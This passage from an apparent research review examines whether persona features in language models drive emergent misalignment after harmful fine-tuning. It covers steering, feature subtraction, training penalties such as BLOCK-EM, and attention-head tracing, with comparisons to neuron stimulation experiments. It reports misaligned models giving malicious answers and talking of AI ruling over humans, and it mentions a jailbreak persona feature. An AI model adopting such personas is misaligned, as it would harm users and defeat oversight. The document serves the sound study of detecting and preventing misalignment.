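So a persona feature can become more active without making the assistant malicious. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which would explain why text about villains isn't enough to make the assistant malicious. If so, the feature would be only part of the cause, and the rest would be whatever determines whose character it describes. The evidence for this is limited because the web-text models had partly stopped behaving like assistants.

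### How the wrong direction can steer a model

Steering along a direction can change behavior because that direction overlaps with another that later layers respond to. Suppose later layers respond to a direction *r*, and a researcher steers along *s*, where both are unit vectors and their cosine is *c*. Adding α times *s* moves the activity along *r* by α*c*. With *c* = 0.3, a push of 10 along *s* has the same effect on *r* as a push of 3 along *r*. The rest of the push, about 9.5, is orthogonal to *r* and is likely to cause side effects.

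The limit on incoherent answers gives some protection against overlap with *r*, because steering along a poorly aligned direction may make the text incoherent before it changes the behavior. A random direction in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with *r*, so steering along it would have to be over 60 times as strong to produce the same shift along *r* as steering along *r* directly. Overlap is therefore a minor concern for random directions, though it remains a serious one for a feature's neighbors.

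In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how neighboring features affect the steering of features related to refusal. For each feature, they found the lowest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary needed weaker steering. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, but closer to −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that pushing along one feature also moves the activity along each neighbor in proportion to their cosine similarity, so the effects add up if the neighbors also promote refusal. Some of the effect that researchers credit to one feature may therefore come from its neighbors.

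In Llama, all 300 of the features the researchers tested eventually raised the refusal rate enough to pass the steering test. The model is unlikely to have 300 separate units for refusal. The researchers had preselected features that were active on the harmful prompts and affected the output, so the figure doesn't apply to features in general. Their keyword-based test also missed over 40% of refusals. Still, the result shows that passing a steering test can be weak evidence that a feature is a real unit. Vetter and colleagues' results with random features suggest that misalignment is much harder to induce by accident than refusal, perhaps because a safety-trained model already tends to refuse but doesn't tend to be cruel.

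Steering can also push the model's activity outside its normal range. Suppose a neuron in a later layer switches on only when its input exceeds 5, and ordinary text never takes that input above 3. Steering that adds 4 to the input could switch the neuron on and change the output. The experiment would then measure a response that the model never gives in normal use.

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humor, at increasing steering strengths. Steering a model toward an extreme trait made coherence collapse sooner and more steeply than steering it away from one. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Good scores on such a test are therefore no sign that steering has left the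 model in a normal state.

Vetter and colleagues' coherence rule excludes the worst cases but is rather permissive. Their judge's instructions describe a score of 50 as an answer that "kind of makes sense but seems a bit confused", and any answer scoring above 50 could count as coherent misalignment. A stronger test would limit steering to the levels a feature reaches on real villains' speech.

### SAE features and simpler directions as controls

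SAE features are generally not the best directions for steering, as one might expect them to be if they were exactly the units a model uses. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) concludes, citing a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, that steering with SAE features is not competitive with simpler methods. It also finds limitations compared with prompting and fine-tuning.

This is weaker evidence against SAE features than it may seem, because the direction that steers best may not be a real unit. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with perpendicular units for cruelty, dishonesty and contempt, behaves like a villain in proportion to the sum of their activations. A push of length 3 along one unit raises the sum by 3. A push of the same length along the average of the three raises each by 1.73 and the sum by 5.2. A persona vector found by subtraction would point roughly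 along that average and would steer better, even though the SAE had found the real units.

The same arithmetic means that the strongest steering direction may not be one of the model's own units. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona might steer strongly because it combines several things that the model represents separately. Knowing how well a direction steers is useful for controlling a model, but it is weak evidence of where one unit ends and the next begins.

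### Subtracting persona features

Vetter and colleagues also ran the reverse test, subtracting the same features from the misaligned models. The table compares four of these features. The first number is the misalignment rate caused by adding the feature to a well-behaved model. The others are the rates that remain after subtracting it from models trained on harmful answers.

| Feature | Induced when added | Medical, after subtraction | Legal, after subtraction | Security, after subtraction |
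|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2, no subtraction* | – | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 36% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| *Gemma 3, no subtraction* | – | 35% | 25% | 27% |
| Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 5% | 16% | 6% |
| AI colonization briefing | 4% | 4% | 9% | 7% |

The two Gemma 2 features induce misalignment about equally well, but only subtracting the first removes nearly all of it. In Gemma 3, a feature for science-fiction scenarios about AI barely induces misalignment, yet subtracting it removes at least as much as subtracting the jailbreak persona in two of the three subjects, and only slightly less in the third. How strongly a feature induces misalignment therefore doesn't predict how much subtracting it removes. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature resembles whatever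 is driving that model's misalignment. Alternatively, the science-fiction feature may mainly affect content. Misaligned models often talk about AI ruling over humans, and a model steered away from that subject would give fewer such answers even if its character hadn't changed.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best steering strength for each feature and subject. More importantly, subtracting a feature can push it below zero, as in the GPT-4o experiments, and Vetter and colleagues report no ablation that sets a feature to exactly zero.

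Adding features that fine-tuning had suppressed also repaired misaligned models. A Llama feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment after medical training from 23% to 2%, and a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 28% to 1%. Loss of polite uncertainty seems an unlikely cause of Gemma 2's misalignment. Many different interventions seem able to move a model back toward normal behavior, so a successful repair doesn't identify the cause.

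Beckmann and Butlin say the first studies of persona vectors confirmed that these vectors are the "mechanistic basis" of emergent misalignment, and they cite steering in both directions as confirmation of a causal role. Steering in both directions establishes that the vectors have a causal influence, but "mechanistic basis" is a stronger claim because it implies that fine-tuned models normally produce misalignment through these vectors.

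### Blocking features during training

A better test of necessity is to prevent persona features from increasing and see whether misalignment still develops. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They picked 20 SAE features that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a model trained on bad financial advice. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty on those features.

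For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

max(0, *z*_new − *z*_old)²,

where *z*_new is the feature's coefficient in the model being trained and *z*_old is its coefficient in the original. If the coefficient goes from 1 to 3, the penalty is 4. If it falls to 0.5, there is no penalty. The rule is reversed for features that fall with misalignment. The researchers add up these penalties, multiply by a weight λ, and include the result in the training loss. Unlike subtraction at a fixed strength, the penalty doesn't push a feature beyond its original level.

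Without the penalty, misalignment rose from 0% to 40%. A moderate penalty (λ = 1,000) cut this to 21%. A very strong one (λ = 100,000) cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and raised incoherence by less than 3 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, so the result is more specific than Nadaf's, in which removing a persona subspace also prevented the model from learning its narrow task.

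Penalizing random features made no difference. Penalizing the features whose activity had changed most, without first steering them to check their effects, helped less than the full method. This agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that changes in activity don't predict causal effects.

The two studies used different SAEs at different layers of the same Llama model, and each found features that can induce and reduce misalignment. This is modest evidence that the general result doesn't depend on one SAE. But neither study checked whether its features match the other's.

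When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the layers after the blocked one, so it did not depend on those layers learning a way around the block. It disappeared when they replaced the blocked layer's activity with the original model's activity while the model wrote its answer, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could steer the model toward misalignment. Blocking these features as well as the original ones kept the rate of misalignment lower.

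In the short run, emergent misalignment depends heavily on this set of features, but it doesn't strictly require them, because further training produces substitutes in the same layer. This would be expected if many directions in a persona subspace could have the same effect. It's also possible that the penalty caused training to create a new mechanism that ordinary fine-tuning would never use. The test doesn't show that any single persona feature is necessary, because it blocked 20 features together, and blocking more features worked better than blocking fewer.

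### Where the persona signal comes from

Izawa and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that write a persona into its activity. They computed persona vectors at many points inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared the vectors' directions. In both models, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at a particular attention layer, and then stayed almost constant.

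An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the layer's persona vector *v* is the sum of one contribution *v*ᵢ from each head. The researchers scored each head by the dot product *v*ᵢ · *v*. These scores add up to the squared length of *v*, so each score is that head's share of the total. If *v* = (3, 4) and two heads contribute (3, 3) and (0, 1), their scores are 21 and 4 out of 25.

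In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits. Steering any one of them strengthened the traits. In Qwen, the researchers also told the model to adopt a persona and then set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, starting with the most important layer, then two others. The traits became much weaker, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

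This comes closer than steering to testing what the model uses, because the persona came from an ordinary instruction. But the heads aren't persona units, since evil, humor and passion all depend on the same three. The difference between those characters must lie in what the heads write. The pattern was also less tidy in two larger models, where several layers had heads of this kind.

Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether misalignment depends on the heads they had traced in three misaligned Qwen models. In each model, they replaced the output of the five top-ranked heads with that of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one, with no loss of coherence. Replacing random heads from the same layers left the rates at 34%, 55% and 43%. The remaining misalignment shows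 that other parts of the model contribute. The test used only nine prompts.

Both studies traced directions found by averaging and subtracting, not SAE features, and focused on the heads that write a persona direction. Showing that the model uses this direction also requires evidence that later layers read it, because they could be responding to something else those heads write.

Steering with persona features has therefore had the expected effect in several models, and the random-feature controls make this result fairly solid. Ablation has also had the expected effect, but only when features were removed as a group and in short training runs. No published study seems to have traced an SAE persona feature from the components that normally produce it to the later ones that use it, so it remains unproven that models normally use any single persona feature.

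### Stimulating neurons in mice

Neuroscientists use the same three tests, and an experiment on mice shows how convincing the adding test can be. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, trained mice to run along a virtual track and lick for sugar water in a reward zone. They recorded about 600 hippocampal neurons at a time and identified the place cells, which are active when the animal is in a certain location. When a mouse reached the middle of the track, they used light to activate place cells for either the reward zone or the start.

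Activating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick too early, as if they had already arrived. Activating the start-zone cells did not increase licking, and the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when the reward-zone cells were activated. On average, only about 14 of the targeted place cells responded in each session. As a control, activating a larger number of neurons that weren't place cells did not increase licking.

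Robinson and colleagues chose the cells by their natural activity before they knew what stimulation would do. They also kept the artificial activity below its natural level, which addresses the concern about pushing a system outside its normal range. Vetter and colleagues likewise chose features before steering and compared them with controls, but they used the steering strength that had the largest effect within the coherence limit. One weakness of the mouse experiment is that the light probably also activated some neurons above or below the ones the researchers could see.

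Even a well-controlled stimulation experiment may not reproduce the brain's own signal. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate mouse neurons that had been active during a memory. These neurons and their neighbors changed their firing, but each place cell still responded to the same locations, and the same pairs of cells still tended to fire together. The network responded with its own patterns instead of copying the imposed one. Similarly, a steered language model might produce a villain because later layers turn an unusual input into a familiar one, even if the added direction does not resemble the model's own villain signal.

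### Has anyone tested a concept cell?

Doctors have stimulated the human brain for much longer. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts how the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the temporal lobes of his epilepsy patients and found that a small number relived vivid moments from their past. The experiences stopped when he turned off the current and returned when he turned it back on. *Cognitive and Emotional Mapping With SEEG* includes a table of later findings, which lists déjà vu, mostly after stimulation of the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, and hallucinated faces after stimulation of part of the right frontal lobe.

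Such effects are rare. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* analyzes 39 Alzheimer's patients in whom doctors had tried many electrode settings. Of the 2,054 stimulated volumes, 66 (3%) produced something like a flashback. It is also unclear whether the flashbacks are memories. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, discusses the possibility that stimulation creates a new mental event, which the patient mistakes for a memory, partly because of the conversation with the surgeon. Similarly, steering could create a model's villainous speech rather than bring out a character the model already had.

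None of this tests a concept cell, because an electrode's current affects many neurons at once, and neighboring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. Stimulating the area around a Jennifer Aniston neuron would therefore activate a mix of unrelated concepts. The method used in mice can target individual cells, but it only works on neurons that make a light-sensitive protein, and these patients' neurons don't make it.

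Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, review the case for concept cells as building blocks of memories of personal experience. The causal evidence they cite concerns whole brain regions. For example, the patient H.M. could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobe on both sides. The evidence for the cells themselves comes from recordings, which show that a neuron that responds to one person can start responding to another after the patient learns to associate the two. The review describes no experiment that stimulated or silenced an identified concept cell, and no published study seems to have done so.

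Researchers have not even tested the effects of artificially activating concept cells, although recordings such as those by Niediek and colleagues are good evidence that the cells are active in normal memory. Researchers can add a persona feature to a model at any strength, but they have less evidence about when the model activates the feature on its own than they do for concept cells.
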